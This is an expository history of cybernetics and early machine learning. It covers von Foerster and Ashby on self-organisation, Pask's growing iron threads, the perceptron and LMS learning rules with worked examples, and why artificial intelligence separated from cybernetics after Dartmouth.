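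The choice of states matters even when nothing grows. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen show that the same system can look self-organising at one level of description and self-disorganising at another. Suppose a room has a front and a back row of four seats each. At first, a visitor always takes the first seat of a row, and is equally likely to choose either row. Later, the visitor always sits in the front row and is equally likely to take any of its seats. R falls from 2/3 to 1/3 for an observer who records the seat, but rises from 0 to 1 for one who records only the row. Von Foerster eventually embraced this conclusion, saying in *Disorder/Order* (1984) that he tended to think people invent order and disorder rather than discover them.

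### Order from noise

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger had argued that living things stay orderly by feeding on the order around them. Von Foerster thought they could also feed on noise, and illustrated this with a box of magnetic cubes.

Each cube is made of a light, nonmagnetic material, with a small flat magnet glued to every face so that either its north or its south pole points outward. Someone shakes the cubes in a box with glass pebbles, which help them slide. If every face of every cube has its north pole outward, the cubes repel each other and stay scattered. If half the cubes instead have one south pole facing outward, most of the cubes end up in pairs. Von Foerster calculated that pairing raises R from 0 to 1/log₂(en), where e is about 2.718 and n is the average number of cubes in each small region of the box. This is 0.21 for 10 cubes per region and only 0.12 for 100.

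He admitted that this was unimpressive. In the more striking version, every cube has three north faces meeting at one corner and three south faces meeting at the opposite corner. Shaking a heap of these cubes builds a large, intricate structure, and an onlooker who did not know about the magnets might attribute the structure to the shaking alone.

The shaking only brings the cubes together in different ways, and the magnets hold some of these arrangements. As in Ashby's growing crystal, each good join can stay while the other cubes keep moving. But the person who glued on the magnets decided what kind of order was possible, and with the wrong magnets no amount of shaking helps. Von Foerster conceded that the example was almost trivial. He hoped for better from the biologist Robert Auerbach, who was to tell the same conference how cells reassemble into organs after an experimenter has separated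 and mixed them. That is a real and remarkable case, though it too depends on instructions already in the cells.

Von Foerster also gave noise a role in learning. Asked whether noise was simply nonsense, he answered that an animal trained in a perfectly regular world never has to test what it has learned, so some irregularity keeps it adaptable. He supported this with an anecdote rather than an experiment. He said his own students remembered a point better if he made a mistake about it.

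### Why no machine organises itself

Von Foerster had opened the talk, given at a conference on self-organising systems, by saying that no such systems exist. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total disorder inside a sealed container cannot fall. If a system in the container becomes more orderly, its surroundings must become more disorderly by at least as much, so a system sealed up alone cannot become more orderly. He kept using the term, but only for systems in close contact with an environment that has available energy and order.

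Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, reached a similar conclusion by logic alone. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, another of Shalizi's notebook entries, sets out the steps. By a system's organisation Ashby meant the rule that takes each present state to the next one, so a system that organises itself has to change its own rule. If the rule depends on the system's present state, there is one larger rule that covers all the states and never changes. If the rule depends on an input from outside, the organisation does change, but the input has changed it. Counting the source of the input as part of the system leads back to one fixed rule.

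The homeostat seems to reorganise itself only if an observer watches the magnets alone. The magnets and switches together follow one rule throughout, and the new behaviour comes from a table of random numbers. Ashby concluded that a machine can be self-organising only as part of a larger whole, coupled to another machine that changes it.

Ashby's argument is sound, but it depends on what he meant by organisation. Shalizi doubts that most people mean a changing rule when they speak of self-organisation. The magnetic cubes obey the same laws before and after the shaking, yet they become more orderly. Ashby's argument therefore rules out a machine that improves its own rules without any outside source of change, but it does not rule out a rise in R.

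Ashby did not think that this made machine intelligence impossible. A machine that settles into an equilibrium keeps some states and abandons others, and he counted this as selection. He even suggested that any isolated system, left long enough, develops its own forms of life and intelligence. Shalizi, who admires him, thinks this is overstated, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all of their possible states and never settle. Even when a system does settle, the result need not be intelligent, since a marble that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl has also performed selection in Ashby's sense.

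### Pask's ear

If a system's order has to come from coupling with its environment, an obvious experiment is to build a machine that can grow its own connections to that environment. Pask tried this with a dish of chemicals.

Pask put small platinum electrodes into a solution of ferrous sulphate and connected them to a supply that delivered only a limited current. Iron came out of the solution and formed threads between the electrodes, mostly where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid, so later current tended to follow it, and a thread that carried no current dissolved again. Because the supply was limited, threads in one place could grow only if threads elsewhere shrank. The network had a simple memory. If Pask changed the pattern of current and later restored it, the old network tended to grow back, faster the longer it had been stable.

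Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* retells the best-known experiment from the memoirs of Stafford Beer, who had been trying out animals and pond life as controllers. One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer cut sections out of some threads and watched them grow back. They then wondered whether the dish could adapt to something it had no means of detecting, and chose sound. They hung a microphone out of a window over Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and rewarded the dish with more current when its electrical output responded. Pask, watching the cell, said it was "growing an ear".

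Pask reported more controlled results at a London symposium in November 1958. According to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, by Bird, Layzell and colleagues, training a dish to distinguish a tone of 50 hertz from one of 100 took about half a day. Pask also grew networks that responded to magnetism and to acidity. The reward was more current, which allowed more growth but did not specify the shape of the threads. Pask contrasted this with a computer, whose builder has to decide what each component does before assembling it.

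The evidence that the dish learned to hear is thin. Beer wrote his account more than forty years later and could not remember exactly how they gave the reward. It does not explain how the sound reached the liquid. Bird and Di Paolo report no count of trials or failures, and no unrewarded dish for comparison, without which a trained response is hard to tell from chance. They say the experimental details are unclear, although Pask continued the work in Illinois, and they know of no independent replication. The growth of the threads is not in doubt. Bird and colleagues photographed a copper thread spreading across filter paper in a similar solution, and *Dendritic organic electrochemical transistors grown by electropolymerization for 3D neuromorphic engineering* (2021) describes branching conductors that grew between gold wires in water. Neither experiment tested whether the threads could learn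 to hear.

A later experiment makes the principle more believable. Paul Layzell used a computer to evolve circuits on a board with about 1,500 programmable switches, keeping the better circuits and varying them. He wanted oscillators of a set frequency, and 10 of 20 runs produced them. To get the search started, he also had to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. A search that rewards results and leaves the means open can therefore find a sense organ that nobody planned, or even one that nobody wanted, because circuits were selected by the reward and not by Layzell's intention. Pask's method also still relied on the designer's selection, since he decided when to raise the current even though he no longer chose the parts.

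Pask (1960), in *The Natural History of Networks*, thought that a scientist who wants to use a network's ability to organise itself has to work like an animal trainer. The trainer learns that a bun helps when the elephant's trunk is drooping but cannot explain how elephants work. This approach is practical, but its results are hard for others to check or build on.

### Conferences, contracts and the Illinois laboratory

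The programme's main record is a series of conference volumes. Marshall Yovits and Scott Cameron edited the papers of the 1959 Chicago meeting as *Self-Organizing Systems* (1960), which includes von Foerster's talk and Pask's paper on networks. Two more volumes followed in 1962. One, also called *Self-Organizing Systems*, included Hans Bremermann's work on evolution as a method of optimisation, an idea related to Layzell's later search. The other came from a symposium at the University of Illinois and contained Ashby's argument. Learning machines such as the perceptron belonged to the same movement.

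The American armed forces paid for much of this. The Office of Naval Research supported Pask's work on networks at Illinois, and in 1961 he acknowledged an air force contract on teaching groups and two companies, Burroughs and Solartron.

Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at Illinois in 1958. He had been working on electron tubes at the university, and spent a sabbatical learning about the nervous system, first with McCulloch at MIT and then with Rosenblueth in Mexico. The backers of his tube research gave the laboratory a little seed money. McCulloch and the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin visited, Pask came regularly, and Ashby joined the faculty.

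Its theoretical work showed how large the problem was. In a 1967 paper on nerve nets, von Foerster calculated that ten neurons can be connected in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 10³⁰, if each may or may not act on every neuron, including itself. For a hundred neurons the number has about 3,000 digits. He concluded that there was no general theory of even modestly complex nets, and used matrix algebra to work out what particular regular nets compute. He was carefully analysing structures that a person had specified, which was rather far from the hope of 1959.

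The most useful product was probably a teaching machine. Pask, his wife Elizabeth and the physicist Robin McKinnon-Wood applied in 1956 for the patent that covered SAKI, which taught people to punch data cards. SAKI timed the learner's answers and stored the times as charges on capacitors. When the learner did well on a character, it allowed less time and dimmed the light that showed which key to press. After a mistake, it allowed more time and brightened the light again. An earlier design had changed the difficulty of every character together, and learners swung between finding the exercise too hard and too easy, much as a badly adjusted servomechanism oscillates. SAKI could bring a novice to expert speed in four to six weeks, and Pask estimated that it cut training time by 30 to 50 per cent. Customers bought or leased about fifty of the machines.

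Pask saw the learner and the machine as one system organising itself. By that description SAKI is a success for the programme, but the learner supplied nearly all the intelligence, and the designers had fixed the speed and accuracy to aim for. Newell's test was that an intelligent system must accomplish harder and harder tasks, and neither the cubes nor the iron threads got far by that measure. The cyberneticians had found several ways to increase order, but no general way to direct the increase towards solving a hard problem.

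The laboratory closed in the mid-1970s, and von Foerster retired in 1976. His associates blamed the closure on the Mansfield Amendment, by which Congress in 1969 stopped the Defense Department from funding research without a direct or apparent relation to a military function. The amendment would have hurt a laboratory that depended largely on military contracts, but it did not end defence funding for research on intelligence, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency was still sponsoring Newell in 1982. Von Foerster had meanwhile turned to the theory of knowledge and the part that observers play in what they describe, work whose military use was much harder to show.

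## How did machines of the 1950s learn from their errors?

Ashby's homeostat searched blindly for better settings, but two learning rules of 1959 used the error to determine which way to change each setting. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, devised one for a machine he called the perceptron. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers at Stanford University, devised the other. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) reports that the two groups worked independently and published within months of each other in 1960. The Office of Naval Research, which also supported Pask, helped fund both projects.

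### The perceptron's rule

Rosenblatt (1958) presented the perceptron as a theory of a "hypothetical nervous system". The perceptron has three kinds of unit. Sensory units respond to points of an image. Each association unit adds up the signals from scattered sensory units, counting some as positive and others as negative, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A response unit then multiplies the signal from each active association unit by an adjustable weight and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether the sum is above zero. In the basic design, the connections to the association units are fixed and only the response unit's weights change.

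The weights do not change after a right answer. If the machine answers "no" when it should have answered "yes", the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every active association unit. After a wrong "yes", it subtracts the same amount from the weight of each active unit. Inactive units did not contribute to the answer, so their weights stay the same.

Suppose a perceptron has to answer "yes" when either of two lamps, A and B, is on. One unit is active when A is on, another when B is on, and a third is always active. The weights start at zero, and a trainer repeatedly shows the machine no lamps lit, then B alone, then A alone, then both.

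| Lamps on | Wrong answer | New weights (constant, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| B | No | 1, 0, 1 |
| None | Yes | 0, 0, 1 |
| A | No | 1, 1, 1 |
| None | Yes | 0, 1, 1 |

After these four corrections the machine answers correctly every time.

The perceptron convergence theorem states that if some set of weights gives the right answer to every stimulus, the perceptron's learning rule will reach such a set in finite time (Rosenblatt, 1962). The starting weights and the order of the stimuli do not matter, as long as each stimulus keeps coming back.

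The usual textbook proof is shorter than Rosenblatt's. It represents each stimulus as a list x of the association units' signals, with the signs reversed if the right answer is "no". A list of weights w is then correct if w·x, the sum of the products, is above zero for every stimulus, and each correction adds x to w. Suppose there is a correct list w* of length 1 for which the sum is always at least some positive number γ. Each correction raises w·w* by at least γ, so after n corrections, starting from w = 0, w·w* is at least nγ. A correction happens only when w·x is zero or negative, so it adds at most R² to the squared length of w, where R is the length of the longest x. After n corrections the length of w is therefore at most R√n. Since w·w* cannot exceed the length of w, nγ ≤ R√n, so n ≤ R²/γ².

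The guarantee is less useful in practice than it sounds. If the best possible weights only just separate the two classes, γ is very small and the limit on n is very large. Rosenblatt considered his bounds poor estimates of the number of steps needed. The theorem also applies only to the stimuli used in training, and only if a correct set of weights exists.

Rosenblatt also proved that a machine that changes its active weights at random after each error will eventually reach a solution, provided that one is attainable and the machine has a finite number of states. He remarked that this procedure, like the homeostat, succeeds in the end but has to search a large range of settings. The perceptron's rule avoids this search by choosing the direction of each change. It can do this because the response is a sum, so the sign of the error and the activity of one unit are enough to decide how that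 unit's weight should change, without reference to the other weights.

### The Mark I

The Cornell laboratory built a perceptron called the Mark I. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with 512 association units, eight response units and a camera that had a 20 × 20 grid of photoresistors in place of film. Each association unit stored its weight as the position of a potentiometer (an adjustable resistor), which a small electric motor turned. At full voltage the shaft made about one-sixteenth of a revolution a minute. To erase the memory before a new experiment, the operator turned a switch and waited, perhaps ten minutes, until the motors became inaudible.

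A person completed the feedback loop. The operator showed the machine a pattern, noted which response units were wrong, and set a switch for each one. In the manual's words, "negative feedback" then flowed to the association units that had produced the error. The operator tested the response again every few seconds and reset each switch once its unit responded correctly.

The Mark I had a total of 920 units of three kinds. Later writers have sometimes described Rosenblatt's network as much smaller. The review *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) criticizes the literature for presenting his first design, which had 1,000 neurons, as a single neuron.

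The Mark I learned to identify eight block letters in random positions over much of its field of view. With five response units, which allow 32 codes, it could also learn all 26 letters, but only in a fixed position. Rosenblatt thought this was about the limit of its capacity. When he tried to teach it the alphabet in two typefaces at once, it got no more than about 85 per cent right, and it was likely to misidentify a letter moved from its learned position.

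The navy also wanted to know whether such a machine could search aerial photographs. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, first trained the Mark I to pick out the letter X. It found every X, but it also responded to 59 per cent of the other letters. It did better with simple silhouettes:

| Target | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ship against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
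| Aircraft inside a protective earth bank | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

These pictures were easier than real photographs. The camera could not register shades of grey, so Murray's team traced the outlines by hand and filled them in. The team always showed the pictures the same way up and ran only a small number of trials. The results show that the machine could generalise to new positions, which a list of memorised pictures would not do, but not that it could interpret photographs.

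According to Lehigh University's exhibition page *Principles of Neurodynamics*, the Mark I Perceptron was the first dedicated artificial intelligence computer and has been at the Smithsonian since 1967. But its inventor, Rosenblatt (1961), insisted in his book *Principles of Neurodynamics* that a perceptron was first of all a model of the brain, and that his programme was not mainly about inventing devices for "artificial intelligence".

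### The Widrow–Hoff rule

Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the machine turned its sum into a yes or a no. The error is then a number, so a near miss calls for a smaller correction than a bad one. Their rule is now known as the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule, and it changes each weight as follows:

change in weight = step size × error × input

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the target is 1, the step size is 0.1 and both weights start at zero. The output is 0, so the error is 1 and the weights become 0.1 and 0.2. The output is now 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5. The error is now 0.5, so the weights become 0.15 and 0.3, and the output rises to 0.75.

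The error halves each time, as it did in the ship's steering gear with a gain of 0.5. The gain here is the step size multiplied by the sum of the squared inputs, 0.1 × (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The same limits apply, so with these inputs a step size above 0.4 makes the error grow.

Widrow and Lehr also give a gain between 0 and 2 as the condition for stability, and recommend 0.1 to 1. The feedback adjusts the machine's own settings, as Ashby had proposed, but here each correction is proportional to the error.

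A machine usually has to learn many patterns, and correcting the response to one disturbs the others. The rule keeps this disturbance small by changing the weights in proportion to the inputs, which is the smallest change that achieves a given correction. Its inventors noticed a second justification only after they had used the rule for several months. The squared error for one pattern is (target − output)², and its slope with respect to any weight is −2 × error × input, so the rule always moves the weights down the slope. Each pattern gives only a rough estimate of the slope of the average squared error over all patterns, but with small steps the inaccuracies tend to average out.

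Widrow and Hoff built a machine about the size of a lunch pail to demonstrate learning from errors, and called it Adaline, for "adaptive linear" (*Adaptive Switching Circuits*, 1960). The operator set a pattern on a 4 × 4 grid of switches, read the error on a meter, and turned 17 knobs, one for each switch and one for a constant. Each knob's adjustment removed a seventeenth of the error. In one test the machine learned to move its needle to 60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F.

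They also worked out how much training such a machine needs, which Rosenblatt's theorem did not cover. If it trains on N patterns, each with n inputs, its error should exceed that of the best possible weights by a fraction of about (n + 1)/N. They tested this with 100 noisy versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a 3 × 3 grid. With the best weights for the whole set, the machine made 12 errors. They then trained it four times, each time on ten patterns chosen at random, and tested it on all 100. It made 25, 19, 20 and 28 errors, an average excess of 91.5 per cent, compared with the predicted 100. Later designers could use the formula as a rule of thumb and collect several times as many examples as inputs.

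The Widrow–Hoff rule treats a sum of 3 as an error if the target is 1, even though the sum is on the correct side of zero, so it sometimes fails to separate patterns that the perceptron's rule would separate. But when no weights can separate the patterns, the perceptron's rule never stops making corrections and often ends up with poor weights, whereas the Widrow–Hoff rule generally keeps the average squared error close to its minimum.

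### From Adaline to the telephone

Widrow came to Adaline through work on signals rather than brains. He and Hoff described a predictor that adds up recent samples, each multiplied by a weight, and they equated its best weights with a discrete form of Wiener's wartime solution. The predictor could find these weights by trial, from its errors as the signal arrived, so it did not need the signal's statistics beforehand. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* shows that he presented this work on adaptive systems in 1960 at the first congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control.

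The same arrangement was also useful on telephone lines. A line smears each pulse of data into the ones after it, which limits how fast a modem can send them. If each pulse leaves an echo half its size one step later, a receiver can cancel that echo by taking the latest sample, subtracting half of the previous one and adding a quarter of the one before that. This leaves only a remnant an eighth the size of the pulse, three steps later. A device that does this is called an equaliser. Its manufacturer can't set the weights in advance, because every connection distorts the signal differently. Instead, a modem can begin by sending a sequence that the receiver already has stored, so the receiver can compare its output with the correct values and adjust the weights after each error.

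An echo canceller works in a similar way. On a long-distance call, part of the caller's voice reflects from the far end and returns late enough to be annoying. The canceller estimates this echo as a weighted sum of recent samples of the outgoing voice and subtracts the estimate from the returning signal. The echo that remains is the error, which the canceller uses to adjust the weights.

Widrow and Lehr credit Robert Lucky and others at Bell Labs with the work that led to commercial equalisers and echo cancellers. Cheong Took (2024), in *Widrow-Hoff LMS Adaline Demonstrator for Schools and Colleges*, considers the LMS rule fundamental to countless signal-processing systems still in use. Widrow had taken the rule from a model neuron into ordinary engineering with its equation unchanged, and engineers could use it without being interested in brains.

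### What a single layer cannot do

Suppose the perceptron with two lamps now has to learn exclusive-or, which means answering "yes" only when exactly one lamp is on. With the same units, starting weights and order of stimuli, the weights reach 1, −1 and 0 by the end of the second round. In the third round all four answers are wrong, and the four corrections cancel out, returning the weights to 1, −1 and 0. The machine therefore gets all four answers wrong in every later round.

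No other weights would help. Here the constant weight is c and the lamps' weights are a and b. With one lamp on, c + a and c + b must both be above zero, so their sum, 2c + a + b, is above zero. With no lamps or both lamps on, c and c + a + b must both be zero or less, so their sum, also 2c + a + b, is zero or less, which contradicts the first result.

A perceptron can detect when exactly one of two lamps is on if it has an extra association unit that fires only when both are on. With weights of 1 for each lamp and −2 for the extra unit, the sums are 0 for no lamps, 1 for either lamp alone and 0 for both. Rosenblatt knew this. He proved that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible image can learn any classification, but admitted that it would need far too many units to be practical. He left readers to check that a machine without association units cannot learn every classification.

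Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that a perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one association unit is connected to all n. Parity is whether the number of lit points is odd, and exclusive-or is its smallest case. Computing parity across the Mark I's grid would require a unit connected to all 400 photoresistors.

The proof begins by replacing each association unit with a combination of units that fire only when every point they watch is lit. Parity depends only on how many points are lit, so averaging a correct set of weights over all rearrangements of the points gives another correct set, in which units that watch equal numbers of points have equal weights. The final sum then depends only on m, the number of lit points. Since m points contain m(m − 1)/2 pairs, m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 triples and so on, the sum is a polynomial in m of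 degree at most k, the largest number of points that any unit watches. To give the parity, the sum must change sign at every step as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k must be at least n.

Minsky and Papert also proved that perceptrons whose units each take input from a limited number of points cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece when the figure can be any size. These theorems are correct and hold however long the machine trains, but they concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that machines with more layers would be no better, but they called this an intuitive judgement and left it as a question for research. Widrow and Lehr later pointed out that a two-layer network with enough units can compute any yes-or-no function. They also considered the single unit's limits partly a strength,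 because a machine that cannot fit everything is more likely to respond sensibly to new patterns.

### Training more than one layer

Such a network was hard to train. The trainer can tell a response unit what its answer should have been, but has no right answer to give a unit in the middle. By 1962 Rosenblatt had tackled this with a correction he called "back-propagating", which used the response unit's error and the sign of the connecting weight to guess whether each association unit should have been on or off. He showed that a rule without any randomness could fail, because two middle units that start with identical weights receive identical corrections and never come to do different jobs. His own rule therefore made its corrections with certain probabilities, and he proved that it would eventually find a solution if there was one. Like the similar guarantee for random changes, this proof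 gives little indication of how long that would take.

To overcome the limits of a single Adaline, Widrow and Hoff developed Madaline, in which several Adalines fed a fixed unit that took, for example, a majority vote. When the vote was wrong, the learning rule adjusted the Adalines closest to changing their answers. Two Adalines feeding a unit that outputs yes only when both do can compute the opposite of exclusive-or, and in the early 1960s the group built a Madaline with 1,000 weights. But only the first layer could learn. Attempts to train several layers failed, and according to Widrow and Lehr, this is why the Stanford group turned to signal processing.

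Their account does not fit the popular story that *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that, because symbolic AI was by then an established field with its own funding and authority, researchers came to read the proofs as showing that the whole approach had to be abandoned. Researchers could instead have read the proofs as a reason to work on networks with more layers. The dates support much of this. Rosenblatt had published the basic limits years before the book, and Newell places the disputes that split artificial intelligence from pattern recognition between 1955 and 1965.

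Hostility to the perceptron also predated the book. In a 1961 preface, Rosenblatt blamed it on the lack of rigour in his early reports, on newspapers, one of which had announced a Frankenstein monster, and on critics who mistook a brain model for an engineering project. He also recommended an article by Minsky as an entertaining statement of the views of "the loyal opposition". The book may still have discouraged funders and students after 1969, but it cannot have begun the decline.

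Researchers later made it possible to train all the layers of a network by replacing the yes-or-no threshold with a smooth curve. With a threshold, a small change to a weight in the first layer usually leaves the final answer unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. With a smooth curve, every weight has some effect, and the Widrow–Hoff idea of moving down the slope of the squared error extends to all the layers. This method is backpropagation, which Paul Werbos published in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed and which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in the 1980s. A network trained this way can develop its own unit for "both lamps on", and so learn exclusive-or without a designer supplying that unit. Widrow's laboratory also returned to neural networks, after some twenty years of signal processing.

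## Why did artificial intelligence separate from cybernetics?

When artificial intelligence got its name in 1955, it was not yet distinct from cybernetics. By the early 1970s, people who wrote programs to prove theorems or play chess worked in a different field from people who developed learning networks like Rosenblatt's. Participants and historians have attributed the split to the programmable computer, one founder's wish to avoid Wiener, the way American universities set up their departments, and military funding.

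Most of the testimony comes from McCarthy and Newell, who were both on the side that prospered and who gave their accounts between 26 and 51 years after the split. McCarthy became interested in machine intelligence at a 1948 symposium at Caltech, where speakers compared the brain with the computer, and he long believed that they had discussed intelligent machines. When he finally looked up the proceedings, he found no hint of it, as he told Nils Nilsson in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). Papers and notes from the 1950s therefore deserve more weight than the recollections where the two can be compared.

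### The proposal and the name

McCarthy, a mathematician, spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Labs. The two then decided to collect papers on machine intelligence, but Shannon wanted a modest title, so they called the book *Automata Studies*. An automaton here is an abstract machine that moves between states according to fixed rules. Several contributors took the title literally and wrote about automata, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. When he named a later summer project, he chose "artificial intelligence" because, as he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast".

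In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked for ten people to work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The first of their seven topics was programming, where they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, more than the machines' lack of speed or memory.

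The 1955 Dartmouth proposal does not list feedback among its seven topics, but it keeps several subjects from cybernetics. Its third topic is "neuron nets", for which it credits McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts, as well as Farley and Clark, who had written about self-organising systems the year before. Other topics include self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought. The proposal also notes that a machine can solve any problem whose answers it can check by trying all possible answers in order, but that this is inefficient. Ashby had met the same difficulty with the homeostat.

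McCarthy remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500, though Judith Hertog, in *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, gives the request as $14,000. Robert Morison, who handled the proposal at the foundation, told the organisers that he and his colleagues found "this new field of mathematical models for thought" hard to grasp and would make only a modest gamble on it. That phrase would have described McCulloch's work equally well. The money arrived in December, after most of the people McCarthy wanted had made other plans for the summer, and he doubted that the project spent all of it.

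### Who came to Dartmouth

The best evidence about the Dartmouth meeting comes from notes that two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, took at the time. Grace Solomonoff used them in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* to work out that the meeting ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August, with three to eight people present on a typical day. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon, who had the most advanced program, came for just a few days.

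Ray Solomonoff's list of those who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop has twenty entries, and three of them are leading cyberneticians: Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow, who had been Wiener's partner in the gunnery work. McCarthy and Shannon had suggested Ashby to the Rockefeller Foundation as early as June 1955. Wiener is not on Solomonoff's list. He appears only near the bottom of a longer list by Trenchard More, which includes people who were merely interested or whom someone had suggested.

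Ashby spoke on 23 July. He described the homeostat and, according to the notes, admitted that it was forgetful and slow. McCarthy held that the only real problem was how to speed up the search. Ray Solomonoff wrote that Ashby felt the same "but has fewer ideas". Ashby's approach differed from McCarthy's, however. He wanted to begin slowly with simple systems, as evolution had, and work up.

The other discussions don't divide neatly into two camps either. McCulloch argued that the brain is a Turing machine, an abstract digital computer. McCarthy tried to interest the group in chess as a joint project, but Minsky strongly opposed it, Bigelow only tolerated it, and the group never found a project to share. Two papers connected with the summer appeared in the proceedings of an engineering symposium that September. In one, Newell and Simon presented a program that proved theorems in logic. In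 the other, Rochester and his colleagues modelled groups of brain cells on a computer.

Melanie Mitchell's *Symbols versus Cybernetics* credits the Dartmouth meeting with distinguishing the new field from several related efforts. The name "artificial intelligence" did eventually set the field apart, but notes from the meeting show that people from those efforts attended and argued. The historian Ronald Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011), which draws on unpublished archives, also treats the relations among cybernetics, automata studies and artificial intelligence in the 1950s as complex. Automata studies belongs in this history because McCarthy chose the new name at least as much to get away from Shannon's modest title, "Automata Studies", as to separate the field from Wiener.

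### Four disagreements that became one

Newell gave the most systematic account of how the fields separated. He thought cybernetics dominated the study of mechanical minds until the mid-1950s. Cyberneticians preferred to describe systems with continuous variables and took the nervous system as their guide, but had no strong views on which tasks a machine should attempt or whether it had to learn. Once computer programs arrived, researchers began to debate all of these issues.

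| Question | Artificial intelligence | Cybernetics and pattern recognition |
|---|---|---|
| What should a theory of intelligence be made of? | Symbols and programs | Continuous variables |
| Which tasks come first? | Solving problems, such as proofs, puzzles and games | Recognising things, such as letters and speech |
| Which science should guide the work? | Psychology | Neurophysiology |
| What should the machine demonstrate? | Good performance on a hard task | Learning |

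A small problem shows the difference between symbols and continuous variables. Suppose a machine has to find how steeply x² + 3x rises. A device that works with quantities can try x = 2, which gives 10, and x = 2.01, which gives 10.0701, and conclude that the slope there is about 7.01. A symbolic program stores the expression as a list, "plus" followed by the two parts to be added, and applies the rule that the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. It then finds the slope of each part by rule, without putting in a number for x, and arrives at 2x + 3, which is exact for every x. In 1958 McCarthy set out to write a program of this kind. The natural method required a procedure that could call itself, which the programming language Fortran did not allow, and this led him to design a new language, Lisp.

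Newell considered this choice more basic than the others. Scientists who adopt one class of systems develop intuitions about what matters and which problems are soluble, and they find it very hard to compare their theories with those of people who have adopted another. Each class also suits particular tasks, as a network of adjustable weights suits recognising letters and a program that rearranges symbols suits logic. The preference for psychology also followed from the choice of tasks. Psychologists of the time did not think in terms of symbols, and most described behaviour as responses to stimuli, but people prove theorems in steps that a psychologist can study and a physiologist cannot yet find in the brain.

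Some early work fits neither column. McCulloch and Pitts had modelled neurons as on-off switches, not continuous systems, and Newell put these models in a third class, systems of logic. He guessed that this class died out because the obvious use for many logical switches is to build a computer, and the researcher then goes back to writing programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program played checkers, told the Dartmouth group about game strategy, but Ray Solomonoff noted that Samuel was "entirely interested in the learning problem". Solomonoff wanted machines that learned by manipulating symbols.

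Newell allowed for such mixtures. He described the years up to the early 1960s as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening", in which everyone knew everyone else's work. The symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes", held at the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, near London, from 24 to 27 November 1958, fits that description. Time's *Machines with Experience* reported psychologists, neurophysiologists and linguists meeting with mathematicians and physicists. In the first volume of the proceedings, Minsky on heuristic programming and McCarthy on "Programs with common sense" appear in the same section as Ashby on habituation, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry. Rosenblatt spoke on the perceptron. McCulloch was there too, according to the entry for the second volume, and so was Pask, with his experiments on growing threads.

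The two fields had not fully separated when Minsky surveyed artificial intelligence in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). He divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and two of these are in the right-hand column of the table. Newell estimated that by 1965 the four disagreements had merged into one and the separation was practically complete. The clearest sign he gives is from 1971, when participants at the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London, decided that the conference would no longer accept papers purely on pattern recognition. Newell thought the decision only recognised what had already happened.

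A citation study gives some independent support for his dating. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the study found research on neural networks more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and that authors in the 1970s and 1980s cited that research much less often.

### Programs in place of machines

McCarthy believed that artificial intelligence began with the decision to program computers instead of building special machines. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays from the late 1980s, he wrote that this idea got its first public emphasis at Dartmouth and that von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. That is too strong for Ashby, because Turing had recommended this approach to him in 1946. McCarthy acknowledged that Turing had also published the idea in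 1950, but when he asked a panel of pioneers in about 1979 who had read the article early on, none of them had.

A program is much easier to extend than a machine made of magnets or motors, because its author can add a new way of searching by adding a few instructions. McCarthy proposed one such method for chess. Once the program finds that the opponent can answer a move by capturing the queen, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. With 30 possible moves and 30 replies to each, checking every pair means looking at 900 positions. If the program examines the best move first and then, for each of the other 29, immediately finds a reply bad enough to reject it, the program looks at only 30 + 29 = 59 positions and makes the same choice. Ashby's machine had no comparable way to abandon a bad line of search early, and had to wait for a magnet to swing too far.

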